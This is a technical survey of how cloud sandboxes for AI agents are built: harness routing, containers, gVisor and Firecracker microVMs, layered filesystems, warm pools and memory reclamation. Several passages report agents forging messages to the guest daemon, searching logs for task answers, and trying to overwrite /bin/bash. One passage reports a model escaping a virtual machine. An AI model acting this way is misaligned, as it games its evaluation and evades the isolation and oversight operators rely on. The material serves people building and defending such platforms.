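# Cloud sandboxes for AI agents: how they start, load files, save and copy their state, and what a guard outside them can control

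## What an agent sandbox is made of

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, runs the commands in it and returns the results to the model, which then generates the next step. Because no human has checked the commands beforehand, operators usually run them in a sandbox, a computer that they can discard afterwards. A sandbox can run on a laptop, but the large services run theirs in data centres, where each sandbox is a small virtual machine or a container and one physical server may hold hundreds.

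In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on the sandboxes he helps build at OpenAI, Bhardwaj (2026) distinguishes product use from research use. Products such as ChatGPT and Codex run users' tasks in sandboxes that need to start fast. Research needs throughput because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at the same task, called rollouts, and a training program adjusts the model based on the results. Agents that search the web can share one container among many requests, according to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), while coding agents commonly get a separate one for each request because their commands change files and processes and would interfere with one another.

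A sandbox's design determines whether the agent can reach the host (the physical server, with its operating system, on which the sandboxes run) or the sandboxes of other customers, called "tenants". It also determines whether anyone outside can see or control what the agent does to the files it was given. Isolating the agent from the host does not by itself provide this visibility or control, and also makes it hard for the host to follow what happens to the files inside.

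### One tool call, from the model to the disk

Much of a coding agent's work is running tests. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs of the harness Claude Code on software-repair tasks, and test commands took up 73% of shell time with one model and 45% with another. After an agent edits a Python project, for example, the model's next reply may be a request to run the tests. The reply specifies a tool, here the shell, and its arguments, here `pytest`, a common Python test program. The harness parses the reply and sends the command to the sandbox platform.

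The command's route from here depends on the platform. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a single unit of which serves about three million sandboxes a day from nearly 160 servers. The caller uses a client library, which sends the command to an API server. That server is the only network path between the trusted machines, where the training programs run, and the machines that execute the model's code. Each sandbox's identifier encodes the host that holds it, so the API server can forward the command without keeping a record of individual sandboxes. On the host, a service named edge passes the command through a channel into the guest, the system inside the virtual machine with its own kernel, processes and files. The guest daemon, the platform's own service inside the guest, receives the command and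 runs it. DSec splits this job between aether, which holds the channel and finds the right terminal session, and chronus, which runs once per session and executes the command.

To do so, chronus starts a shell, and the shell starts pytest as a process, a running program with its own memory. A process cannot access a disk directly. It must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel runs with full privileges on the processor and controls memory, files and devices. There are separate system calls for opening a file by name, reading from it and writing to it. If the guest's kernel already holds the requested data in memory, it returns them at once. Otherwise its disk driver requests blocks by number, and the processor switches from the guest to the host. There the virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that set up the virtual machine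 and emulates its devices, fetches the blocks from a local file or from network storage. When the tests finish, their output returns by the same route to the harness, which adds it to the conversation and calls the model again.

The guest daemon is the weak spot in this route because it runs inside the machine that the agent controls. Reports from inside the guest are therefore only as reliable as the protection around the programs that produce them. DeepSeek's engineers caught agents sending crafted messages to chronus's sockets to forge user requests, and searching its logs for leftover answers to the task. Because chronus calls `/bin/bash` for some operations, agents also tried to overwrite that file to insert commands into later sessions.

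Platforms also differ in where they run the harness. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud agents whose harness runs inside the microVM (a virtual machine with few emulated devices) alongside the tools it starts, with only the model outside. The command to run the tests then arrives in the model's reply and the harness starts the process locally, so the host never sends the guest a separate command. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues instead for running the harness apart from the sandbox, keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, and logging every model call, tool call and result outside the sandbox. DeepSeek moved its harness for reasons that have little to do with security. The harness used to run inside the GPU training job, so it stopped whenever the cluster interrupted that job, while the sandbox kept running. Since version 4.1 of its model, DeepSeek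 has run the harness and its tools together in a sandbox, which a separate container manages.

A harness outside the sandbox logs every command the model requests, but not what those commands do. "Run the tests" is one line in the log, but the process it starts may read, write and delete thousands of files.

### Containers, virtual machines and the shared kernel

The simplest way to run an agent's command is to start it as an ordinary process on the host. Bhardwaj begins with this design because it is the fastest and shows what goes wrong. The process makes system calls directly to the host's kernel and can probe it for flaws, and a loop that keeps starting processes can bring down the whole server. A container fixes some of these problems. It is still a group of ordinary processes, but Linux uses "namespaces" to restrict what the group can see, giving it its own list of processes and its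 own tree of mounted filesystems, and "cgroups" to limit its processor time and memory. Processes in one container cannot refer to another container's files, but all containers make system calls to the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is open to all of them.

An agent can crash the kernel by accident. On DSec, an agent ran `grep`, a text search, over every directory from the root down. The search reached `/proc/kpagecgroup`, a special file that exposes the kernel's bookkeeping, and reading it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek puts its containers inside larger virtual machines, partly to add another boundary between them and the physical machine.

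A virtual machine has its own kernel. The processor runs the machine in a separate mode that gives this kernel full control of the guest but none of the host. An agent that compromises the kernel therefore controls only its own virtual machine. To reach the host, it must find a second flaw, either in the VMM's emulated devices or in the host kernel's support for virtualization. Bhardwaj notes that attackers have done this and expects it to happen more often as models improve. He still advises anyone building an agent sandbox platform to start with microVMs, because engineering can make up for lost speed but can't undo a breach. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known microVM monitor. gVisor, which handles system calls with a kernel written as an ordinary program, falls between a container and a virtual machine.

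Stronger isolation takes more time and memory. Every request that needs the host makes the processor switch out of the guest and back, which is slow, and the host does not automatically get back memory that a guest has used.

### Files, blocks and layers

A guest can reach its files in two ways. With file access, a program on the host serves a folder, and the guest sends it each file operation to carry out. With block access, the host provides a virtual disk made of numbered blocks, and the guest's kernel keeps its own filesystem on it. That filesystem has a record for each file, called an inode, which lists the blocks that contain the file's data. Bhardwaj compares file access to a shared folder and calls it inefficient, since every operation has to leave the guest. With a block device, the guest can work from its own caches and exits only when it needs the disk. DeepSeek's Firecracker machines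 use block access, partly because Firecracker does not support virtio-fs, a protocol for sharing a host's folder with a guest.

Whether a sandbox's storage is served as files or as blocks affects what a guard outside it can control. A program that serves files receives an operation on a particular file, while one that serves blocks receives a block number and some bytes and has to work out which file they belong to.

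Most file operations do not reach the disk when they happen, because the kernel keeps file data in memory, in the page cache. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the data there so that the next read need not touch the disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that writes also go into the page cache first, where the kernel marks the changed pages as "dirty" and eventually writes them to the storage device. This process is called writeback. According to an O'Reilly text on the subject, it happens when free memory falls below a threshold, when dirty data reach a certain age, or when a program calls `sync` or `fsync`. Programs can also bypass the cache, but normal reads and writes go through it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*. An observer at the disk therefore sees writes late and may not see repeated reads at all.

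A sandbox's files rarely come as one piece. Linux can stack several directory trees and present them as one with its overlay filesystem, which Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes in the kernel's documentation. The lower layers are read-only and one upper layer takes all changes. Suppose that the project contains `config.py` in a lower layer:

- If a program reads the file, the overlay serves it from the lower layer.
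- If a program opens it for writing, the kernel first copies the whole file to the upper layer, and from then on every access goes to the copy. The copying takes place even if the program then changes nothing.
- If a program deletes it, the kernel puts a marker, a "whiteout", in the upper layer. The original stays where it was, and the merged view no longer shows it.

Because nothing ever changes a lower layer, any number of sandboxes can use the same one. Each needs an upper layer of its own.

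DSec builds its environments in layers. From the bottom up, these are a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the task's code repository, toolkits such as the harness, and a writable layer. The main reason for separating them is easier maintenance. If DeepSeek packed each workspace and its toolkits into one image, upgrading *k* toolkits would mean rebuilding on the order of *k* · *N* images, where *N* is the number of workspaces. With separate layers, it rebuilds only *k*. The difference is large, since the container side alone used 102,171 workspaces in one week of early 2026. For microVMs, the host supplies read-only disks and a writable one, and the guest's kernel merges them into a file tree that exists only inside the guest.

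The overlay is one case of copy-on-write, in which several users share the same data until one of them changes it, and the system then copies only the affected part. An overlay copies whole files, so changing one byte in a 1 GB file means copying the full 1 GB. Some Linux filesystems, including XFS, copy only the affected blocks. Bhardwaj uses this for virtual disks. A new sandbox's disk takes almost no time to create because it shares every block with a base image, and each shared block is copied only when it is first written to. Kernels do the same with pages of memory.

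### How agent work differs from other cloud work

Data centres ran short-lived virtual machines and containers long before there were AI agents. They used them mostly for serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider starts on demand and stops seconds later. Zheng and colleagues compared their measurements of coding agents with published figures for three older kinds of workload.

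| | Serverless functions | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.1–2 s | long-running | minutes to hours | 5–11 min |
| Image size | about 50 MB | 100 MB–1 GB | 1–10 GB | 2.9–17.3 GB |
| State | none | outside the service | inside | inside running processes |
| CPU use | brief spike | 10–40% | 80–100% | 8–13% of one core on average |
| Peak memory against average | 1.5× | 2–3× | about 1× | up to 15.4× |
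| After a forced stop | retry | move elsewhere | progress lost | conversation with the model lost |

The agent column comes from one harness on one 24-core machine, and the 15.4 figure comes from the most extreme task, whose memory briefly rose to 4 GB from an average of 264 MB. The last row applies to a harness that runs inside the sandbox, as this one did. Such work is unpredictable even when repeated. The same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, and the model wrote a different solution each time.

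DeepSeek's figures were sampled from production in early 2026 and cover training and evaluation at one company. Requests arrive in bursts. A typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short window, because a training batch cannot use a sandbox until its environment is ready.

Once running, about 90% of the sandboxes use at most 5% of the processor capacity they requested, averaged over their lifetimes. For a sandbox that requested four cores, that is at most a fifth of one core, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Use is this low because the sandbox is idle while the model generates its next reply. The same pattern appears outside training. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports spiky use in more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, and in controlled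 tests the tool sandboxes were mostly idle, with sharp peaks during tool calls.

Idle sandboxes still have to be kept, because the next command depends on the files, packages and services that earlier ones left behind. On DSec the median lifetime is 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 for microVMs, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. They occupy memory the whole time, which adds to the cost of running an agent. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the cost of running agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks between the model and the sandbox. The sandbox's processor and memory made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. As models get cheaper, the sandbox becomes the larger part of the total cost.

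The last difference is that agent sandboxes share few images. Serverless platforms typically start many copies of a few images, so a server can keep the popular ones on its own disk. Each agent task needs its own repository and its own versions of the dependencies. Within one DSec job, the median container image serves three sandboxes and the median microVM image serves one; at the 90th percentile, the numbers are only 28 and three. The images and workspaces active in a single week total more than 130 TB, far more than any one of DeepSeek's servers can store, so when a burst of requests reaches a server, most of the files it needs are not on that server's disk.

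## From a request to a running virtual machine

A sandbox begins as a request to an API. On DSec, the caller states which type of sandbox it wants, which environment to load, how much processor time and memory the sandbox may use, what it may reach on the network, and how long it may sit idle before the platform removes it. Huang and colleagues report that, at peak, one DSec unit handles more than 5,000 of these requests a second and keeps about 380,000 sandboxes alive. If the load were spread evenly over nearly 160 servers, each server would start about 31 sandboxes a second and keep about 2,400 alive.

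### Choosing a server

The request first goes to an access service, which authenticates the caller and checks its permissions and quota. The caller may be an agent. DSec lets an authorized agent or harness open a subproject, pass on part of its quota and grant permissions there, but only permissions it already holds.

A placement engine then picks a server. It discards servers that are unhealthy or lack the required hardware, samples a few of the rest at random and takes the least loaded. It samples because a monitoring service updates its load figures only periodically. If every copy of the engine compared all the servers during a burst, they would all choose the same one and keep sending requests there until the next update.

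Random sampling spreads the requests out, and comparing several sampled servers evens the load further. If 32,000 requests, the size of DeepSeek's largest jobs, were assigned to 160 servers purely at random, the average server would get 200 and the busiest about 240. Choosing the less loaded of two random servers each time would keep the busiest within a few requests of 200, if the load figures were current.

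The reports are never fully up to date, so each copy of the engine adds its own recent placements to the last report. The edge service on the chosen server, the host program that later passes commands to the guest, then checks the server's actual capacity. If there is too little, it rejects the request and the engine tries another server. Neither the engine nor the monitoring service needs to keep data across a restart, because the monitoring service can rebuild its data by querying the servers again.

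Once the edge service accepts a request, it prepares the disks and network and starts the sandbox. This requires no large download because most of the image stays on DeepSeek's distributed filesystem until a program reads it. To control network access, the edge service installs eBPF programs, small filters that run inside a kernel. They reject traffic unless its address, port and protocol are on the task's list. For example, a task may be allowed to fetch Python packages but not JavaScript ones. DSec can change the list while the sandbox runs.

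### How Firecracker runs a guest

For a microVM, starting the sandbox means starting Firecracker. Amazon wrote it for Lambda, its service for serverless functions. Lambda had previously put each customer in a separate virtual machine and each of the customer's functions in a container. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that this earlier design traded security against compatibility and made it hard to pack work efficiently onto machines of fixed size.

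Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets ordinary programs use the processor's virtualization features. Each guest has its own Firecracker process on the host. The process sets aside memory for the guest and runs one thread for each of the guest's virtual processors. That thread calls KVM to run the guest, and the physical processor executes the guest's instructions directly. When the guest does something that needs the host, such as writing to a device's control register, the processor stops running the guest's code. Firecracker emulates the device's response, and the thread calls KVM again to resume the guest. Two more threads emulate the devices and handle API calls, according to *what is firecracker*, an explainer from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. Because each guest runs as a single process on the host, an operator can list it with `ps`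 and stop it with `kill`.

Four API calls are enough to start a Firecracker guest. The first three specify the kernel file, the disk and the network interface, and the last starts the machine. Firecracker loads the kernel directly into the guest's memory, without a BIOS or bootloader.

QEMU, the standard general-purpose VMM, emulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines in 2020 and emulated little more than a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. Its network card and disk follow virtio, a standard for guest kernels written to run in a virtual machine. The guest's driver and the VMM share a ring of requests in the guest's memory. To read from the disk, the driver adds requests to the ring and notifies the VMM, which copies the blocks from a file on the host into the guest's memory.

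A third virtio device, vsock, connects programs in the guest with programs on the host. It identifies them by a machine number and a port, so the host can reach the guest daemon even if the sandbox has no network address. DSec uses vsock to connect the edge service to the guest daemon in its virtual machines.

Firecracker gives the guest a disk but no shared folder, for security reasons. Agache and colleagues point out that filesystems are large and complex, and that a guest limited to block requests cannot reach much of the filesystem code in the host's kernel.

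The small code base initially made disk access slower. The version that Agache and colleagues tested handled disk requests one at a time, which limited a guest to about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. It also did not carry out the guest's requests to flush data to the disk, so the guest could lose data in a crash after supposedly saving it. The researchers expected to fix both problems.

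The list of devices has grown since then. According to its release notes, Firecracker 1.14 (December 2025) added virtio-pmem, which maps a host file into the guest's address space, and ways to add and reclaim guest memory. Firecracker 1.16 (June 2026) can attach PCI devices to a running guest as a preview feature, although the original design left out PCI.

Amazon also prepared for a guest that takes control of the VMM. Before Firecracker starts, a program called the jailer confines it to a directory that contains only the Firecracker binary and the few files this guest needs. The jailer also gives it a separate process list and network, removes its administrator rights and restricts it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. A guest that exploited a flaw in Firecracker would control a process on the host but still have to break out of these restrictions.

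### From starting the VMM to the first command

Firecracker's well-known boot time is 125 ms, but sources measure it differently. Browserbase counts from the launch of the VMM. Firecracker's specification counts from a later point, when the VMM receives the command to start the guest, until the guest kernel launches `/sbin/init`, its first program. The 125 ms limit applies to a guest with two virtual processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. Starting the VMM process beforehand takes around 12 ms on one type of Amazon server, and under 60 ms in general. Choosing the server also adds time, typically less than 20 ms on Lambda.

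Agache and colleagues measured how long the VMM took to start and the kernel took to boot. The guest's first program only wrote to a port, and each VMM exited when it received that write. When they started and configured Firecracker beforehand, it booted the guest about twice as fast as a minimal build of QEMU. When they included process start and configuration, Firecracker's time fell between those two. They then booted 1,000 guests, 50 at a time, and 99% of those with a preconfigured VMM were up within 146 ms.

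The guest kernel affected boot time more than the VMM did. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 ms longer in the same setup, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate and partly because it loaded drivers it did not need. Smaller delays came from decompressing the kernel (about 40 ms), logging to the serial console (up to 70 ms) and adding a network interface (about 20 ms).

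The guest's startup work after its kernel boots can take even longer. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), the programmer Julia Evans estimates that full Ubuntu guests for a puzzle site took "maybe 2-3 seconds" to start, compared with about a minute for the rented cloud machines she had used before. An image built for sandboxes can leave out most of Ubuntu's background services and start the guest daemon almost at once.

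A DSec sandbox can boot in a fifth of a second and still be slow to run its first test. Commands can reach it only after aether, the part of the guest daemon that holds the channel to the host, has connected to the edge service. The first command must then wait for a shell session to start. It also reads many programs and libraries for the first time, and DSec must fetch some of them over the network.

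The VMM's memory is also a small part of the total. Agache and colleagues measured the overhead beyond the memory configured for the guest at about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor (which shares much of Firecracker's code), and 131 MB for QEMU. With 800 guests, a number DeepSeek has run on one server, the overhead would be 2.4 GB with Firecracker and 105 GB with QEMU, but the memory inside the guests is the larger problem at that density.

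### Warm pools

Lambda sometimes has to create a microVM while a user waits, and Amazon considers even 125 ms too long for that. Each server therefore keeps a small pool of microVMs that have already booted. Agache and colleagues calculate its average size with Little's law:

pool size = creation rate × creation time

With a boot time of 125 ms, the pool needs one spare microVM for every eight creations a second. A server with DSec's average of 31 creations a second would need about four spares, or more than 90 if each guest took three seconds to become ready. Fast booting therefore saves memory even when the pool spares users the wait.

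The formula gives an average, but agent training sends requests in bursts. If a few hundred requests reached the server at once, they would empty a pool of four almost immediately. The spares also have to suit the request. Lambda can boot a generic guest and load the customer's function into it later. DSec's microVMs used only two base images during the week that Huang and colleagues examined, so DeepSeek could in principle boot generic guests too. But those microVMs drew on 53,590 different workspaces, so a generic guest would still lack the files for its task.

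A spare guest uses almost no processor time, but it occupies memory. Agache and colleagues put memory at roughly 40% of a server's purchase price, so an idle guest should cost about 40% as much as a busy one if the platform can sell the unused processor time to someone else. Platforms can also avoid booting by restoring a saved copy of a guest that has already started.

DSec's FnCall service handles short tasks that produce nothing later commands need, such as compiling a program or checking an answer to a programming puzzle. It runs each task in an existing container and then removes what the task left there. Huang and colleagues call this cleanup "best-effort", so some leftovers may still be there when the next task runs. Lambda also reuses its guests, but only for the same customer's function.

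### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines compared

Firecracker needs KVM, which uses the processor's virtualization features. A virtual machine rented from a cloud provider often doesn't expose those features, in which case the operator has to rent whole physical servers, known as bare metal. Some providers allow nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, but this slows exits from the inner guest.

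gVisor, which Google developed, does not need virtualization hardware. It places a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go. When a process in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries out the operation in its own code where it can. It turns to the host's kernel for the rest, so the agent no longer calls that kernel directly and has fewer of its flaws within reach. In exchange, system calls take longer. Browserbase puts the overhead at 10–30% for programs that make many of them.

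The Chinese company Tencent runs millions of sandboxes a day for agent training. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain why it uses gVisor for this. They find gVisor much cheaper than microVMs on bare metal because it works inside regular virtual machines. They also say that it fits Tencent's existing container systems, makes GPUs easier to use and means that engineers don't have to maintain guest kernels.

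Compatibility is difficult because gVisor has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux one system call at a time. Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 software tasks under gVisor and under runc, the standard program for running containers directly on the host's kernel. Under runc, 86.78% passed, compared with 85.18% under gVisor at first and 86.91% after repairs. One bug made the terminal program tmux use almost a full processor core while idle. Another kept gVisor from sending a modification notice to programs watching a file when a program emptied that file on opening it.

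Some failures had other causes. One build that often failed under gVisor also failed in five of seven runs under runc, because one part of it deleted a directory while another was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls only made this collision more likely.

Although the totals were nearly equal after the repairs, gVisor was three percentage points ahead of runc on one set of tasks and about one point behind on another. Tencent's engineers found the bugs using the same tasks they used to measure the improvement, so other software may well expose further gaps. Their result is still good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary coding tasks, which make up most of the test.

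| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that receives the agent's system calls | the host's | gVisor's own, in user space | the guest's | the guest's |
| Software it can run | most Linux programs | most Linux programs, with some gaps | Linux programs, including those that need their own kernel | other operating systems as well |
| Main costs | very low overhead | slower system calls | a guest kernel and about 3 MB for Firecracker | a full guest system and about 131 MB for QEMU |
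| Inside a rented virtual machine | yes | yes | only with nested virtualization | only with nested virtualization, or slowly |

DeepSeek offers four types of sandbox because its tasks have different requirements, and the caller must choose one. The types are FnCall, containers for most software engineering, Firecracker microVMs for security tasks and others that need stronger isolation, and full QEMU machines for Android and graphics. Containers start faster and use less memory than microVMs, and only the full machines can run a complete commercial operating system.

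Containers also make it easier to rent extra capacity. When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80% busy, the placement engine sends some container requests to virtual machines in the cloud. In one unit, 200 of these machines handle about 30% of the peak overflow. All other types of sandbox stay on DeepSeek's own servers.

### How far the boundary can be trusted

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits in August, reports that a cyber-capable model escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine. Firecracker lowers this risk by emulating fewer devices. Each emulated device is host code that processes data from the guest, and a guest can look for input that the code mishandles. Firecracker is also written in Rust, a language designed to rule out many of the memory errors that attackers exploit.

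But an agent's sandbox needs at least a disk and usually a network, and the code for these devices still reads requests the guest writes. The US standards institute NIST lists a flaw in Firecracker's own device code, which the project fixed in April 2026. Firecracker also depends on KVM, just as QEMU does, so changing the VMM does not remove KVM's roughly 120,000 lines of code from the host's kernel.

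Data can also leak without any flaw in the VMM. Guests on one server share the processor's caches, and a program can sometimes infer what another guest is doing from how long its own memory accesses take. Agache and colleagues therefore advise operators to switch off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on one processor core, and to prevent guests from sharing files or identical memory pages. But dense platforms rely on sharing to keep costs down. DeepSeek, whose sandboxes all serve its own training and evaluation, can accept more sharing than a company that runs its customers' agents side by side.

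The channel to the guest daemon gives the agent another way to attack the host, because a program on the host has to read replies that the agent may have forged. On Lambda, one host process manages the microVMs of many customers and exchanges messages with a small program inside each. Agache and colleagues treat this messaging protocol as part of the security boundary. An agent platform uses such a channel for every command, and emulating fewer devices does not protect the host program that reads the replies.

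## Keeping many idle virtual machines in memory

A server full of agent sandboxes usually runs out of memory before processor time. According to Huang and colleagues, one DSec unit has about 250 TB of memory, or roughly 1.6 TB per server. With 800 microVMs on a server, each has about 2 GB, including its kernel. Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit with containers. If every task reserves its peak of 2–4 GB, a machine with 128 GB holds only 32 to 64 tasks, which use less than 36% of its processor capacity.

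In these runs, the harness used about 185 MB of memory throughout. Tests, package installations and other tools raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. With the model Claude Haiku 4.5, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time, but 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB occurred during them. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding figures were 35.8% and 67.3%. *AgentLens* (2026) reports different patterns in two other harnesses, with occasional large spikes in SWE-agent and slow, steady growth in CAMEL.

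A coding agent's sandbox is idle most of the time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 production sessions of coding agents, and the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. It spent the rest waiting, for example for a person's approval or next instruction. Most waits lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight, and the sandbox kept its resources throughout.

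### Why the host does not get the memory back

When a program in a container exits, the host's kernel frees its memory at once. In a virtual machine, two kernels manage memory. The guest's kernel hands out 4 KiB pages from what it treats as the machine's physical memory, and the host supplies real memory for each page when the guest first touches it. When the program exits, the guest's kernel puts the pages on its own list of free pages but doesn't notify the host. The host therefore leaves the real memory in place, so a test run that needs 2 GB for two seconds can occupy 2 GB of the host's memory until the sandbox shuts down.

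*Hibernate Container* (2023) explains that Linux works this way because its developers optimized it for physical machines, where no one else could use the freed memory. The guest's page tables, which record where its memory is, don't help the host identify idle pages either. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guest kernel typically maps all of its memory at boot, so idle pages look the same as pages in use.

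Cached files also take up memory. When a guest reads from its virtual disk, the host can keep the data in its page cache, and the guest's kernel keeps another copy in its own. If 500 guests read the same 200 MB of Python libraries, the host holds one copy and the guests hold 500 more, which take up 100 GB. The guests tend to keep their copies because a kernel evicts cached files mainly when memory runs short, and callers often request more memory than the task needs.

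### Taking back free pages

A balloon device lets the host reduce a guest's memory. Its driver runs in the guest, allocates pages so that no other program can use them, and reports those pages to the host. The host then reuses the physical memory behind them. When the guest needs more memory, the host signals the driver to release some pages.

The operator has to choose how far to shrink the guest. Wu and colleagues, who designed Tide, argue that no fixed size is safe for an agent. A guest with just enough memory for a waiting harness has too little for the next test run. Its kernel then has to search for memory to free while the tests wait, and the tests may fail. The platform can't reliably enlarge the guest in time because a tool's memory needs aren't known until it runs.

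Free-page reporting uses the same device but doesn't change how much memory the guest has. The guest's kernel periodically scans its free pages and reports large free blocks to the VMM, which has the host's kernel release the memory behind them. If the guest uses one of those pages again, the host supplies new memory, as it did the first time.

By default, the guest reports a block only when it contains 512 free pages (2 MiB), so a single page in use keeps the other 511 from being reported. This is common with agents because the long-lived harness and the short-lived tools take pages from the same blocks. In *ParaCell*, Wu and colleagues sampled Claude Code's memory once a second during software-repair tasks and found that managing it in 2 MB units instead of 4 KB units wasted 23.3% on average. An operator can set a smaller block size, but the host uses 2 MB pages to speed up address translation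 in virtual machines and has to split such a page to release part of it.

Both the balloon and free-page reporting depend on a driver inside the guest. An agent that takes control of its guest's kernel can turn off reporting and keep the memory, so an operator who counts on getting that memory back needs a way to stop such a guest.

### Evicting cold file data

Cached file data are not free memory, so the guest does not report them. DeepSeek therefore runs DAMON, a Linux tool for monitoring memory use, inside its guests. The processor marks a page when a program accesses it. Checking every page's mark would take too long, so DAMON groups neighbouring pages into regions and samples them at random, as *Flexible Swapping for the Cloud* (2024) describes. The guest's kernel evicts file pages that have gone unused for longer than a set time. It merges neighbouring free pages into larger blocks,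 and free-page reporting can return a block to the host once it reaches 2 MiB.

*Flexible Swapping for the Cloud* objects that DAMON could not read the tables in which the host tracks a guest's memory, and that other researchers had found it imprecise. DeepSeek avoids the first problem by running DAMON in the guest. Imprecision does limited harm because DeepSeek evicts only file pages. The guest can drop an unchanged page without writing anything, and a wrong guess leads to one extra read.

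### One host copy for many guests

DAMON removes duplicate file data after a while, whereas virtio-pmem with DAX avoids creating duplicates. The VMM maps a file on the host into the guest's memory, where it appears as a storage device that the guest can read like memory. DAX, short for "direct access", lets the guest's filesystem use those pages without copying them into the guest's page cache. When pytest loads a library in one guest, the processor reads it from the host's page cache. A second guest with the same base image reads the same physical memory. Once the mapping exists, these reads no longer reach the host as disk requests, so less of this activity can be observed from the host.

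The guest pays for this with memory of its own. Linux keeps a 64-byte record, `struct page`, for each 4 KiB page, and it needs one for every page of the pmem device, even if no program ever reads it:

64 bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes = 1/64

The records for a 128 GB device therefore take up 2 GB of guest memory. If 800 guests each had such a device, the records would take up 1.6 TB, about all the memory of an average DSec server. A 4 GB base image needs only about 64 MB of records. The device reduces a guest's memory use only if the guest would otherwise have cached more than 1/64 of the device's contents.

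The first read of each piece of data can also be slower, because the program may have to wait while the host sets up the mapping and fetches the data. With an ordinary virtual disk, the guest's kernel can read ahead and combine several requests into one.

DeepSeek therefore uses pmem with DAX for its read-only base images and toolkits, and DAMON with free-page reporting for the larger writable disks. Sharing also helps most with the base images, because DSec's microVMs use just two of them, while many guests could rarely share one host copy of a workspace.

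### DeepSeek's comparison

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on servers with 192 processor cores and 1.5 TB of memory. They ran a real agent-training workload on Firecracker in four configurations: with none of these methods, with pmem and DAX, with DAMON and free-page reporting, and with all of them.

Pmem with DAX reduced peak host memory by 40.2%. If memory were the only limit and the saving held at higher density, the same server could hold about two-thirds more guests. DAMON with reporting left the peak largely unchanged, but memory use summed over the whole run fell by 21.2%, possibly because DAMON evicts data only after they have gone unused for a while, by which time the peak may have passed. This saving is most useful when jobs overlap and a new job can use memory an older one has released. All the methods together used the least memory overall, though Huang and colleagues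 don't give a percentage.

Pmem also raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%, possibly because of the slower first reads. For servers short of processor time, the engineers suggest using free-page reporting alone with an ordinary virtual disk. Their comparison covers one workload and measures memory and processor use, but not how long individual tool calls took.

### Tide: reclaiming memory between phases

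DAMON has to infer from past accesses which memory an agent still needs. The harness has better information because it can tell when it is waiting for the model and when a tool has exited, and Tide passes this information to the host. The host can then discard an exited tool's private memory, which will never be needed again, but it must save a waiting harness's memory to disk before reusing the space.

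To keep the two apart, Tide's modified guest kernel gives the harness and each tool call separate "arenas", sets of 2 MB blocks that nothing else uses. A program called Anchor runs in the guest outside these arenas. It handles model requests and tool calls for the harness, which cannot run while its memory is on disk. A typical turn has five steps:

1. The harness gives its model request to Anchor, which forwards it to the model.
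2. Anchor waits for a grace period, in case the reply comes quickly. If every subagent in the harness is also waiting, it suspends the harness, and the VMM moves the harness's arena to disk.
3. When the model finishes reasoning, Anchor asks the VMM to start loading the arena again. It resumes the harness once the reply arrives.
4. If the model has requested a tool, Anchor starts the tool in a new arena. The harness's arena can go back to disk while the tool runs.
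5. Anchor stores the tool's output outside its arena. Once the tool and all its child processes have exited, the VMM discards the arena.

Short commands such as `ls` run without an arena because creating one would cost too much for so little work.

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six command-line tasks with three harnesses, one run per task and harness. The baseline was Firecracker with free-page reporting. Tide reduced memory use over time by 45.3% with OpenCode, 41.0% with OpenClaude and 34.2% with Codex, and the harnesses took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively. With HyperAlloc, an earlier system in which the VMM takes back free guest pages itself, memory use stayed within 3% of the baseline because the tools used little memory. Most of Tide's saving therefore probably came from moving the waiting harness to disk. The tasks were also a poor test of the large bursts that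 Zheng and colleagues measured.

The percentages also leave out memory that was already in use when each replay began, so the saving for a whole guest is smaller. Tide requires changes to the guest's kernel, the VMM and the harness. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as Anthropic recommends, the guest has no harness memory to move.

### When reclaiming backfires

A program has to wait when the memory it needs is on disk. A 185 MB harness occupies about 45,000 pages. Fetching them one at a time, at 0.1 ms per read, would take 4.5 seconds, while reading them all together at 2 GB a second would take about 0.1 seconds. Tide therefore loads pages in advance, but the harness still has to fetch some individually, and Wu and colleagues attribute the extra running time to these individual reads.

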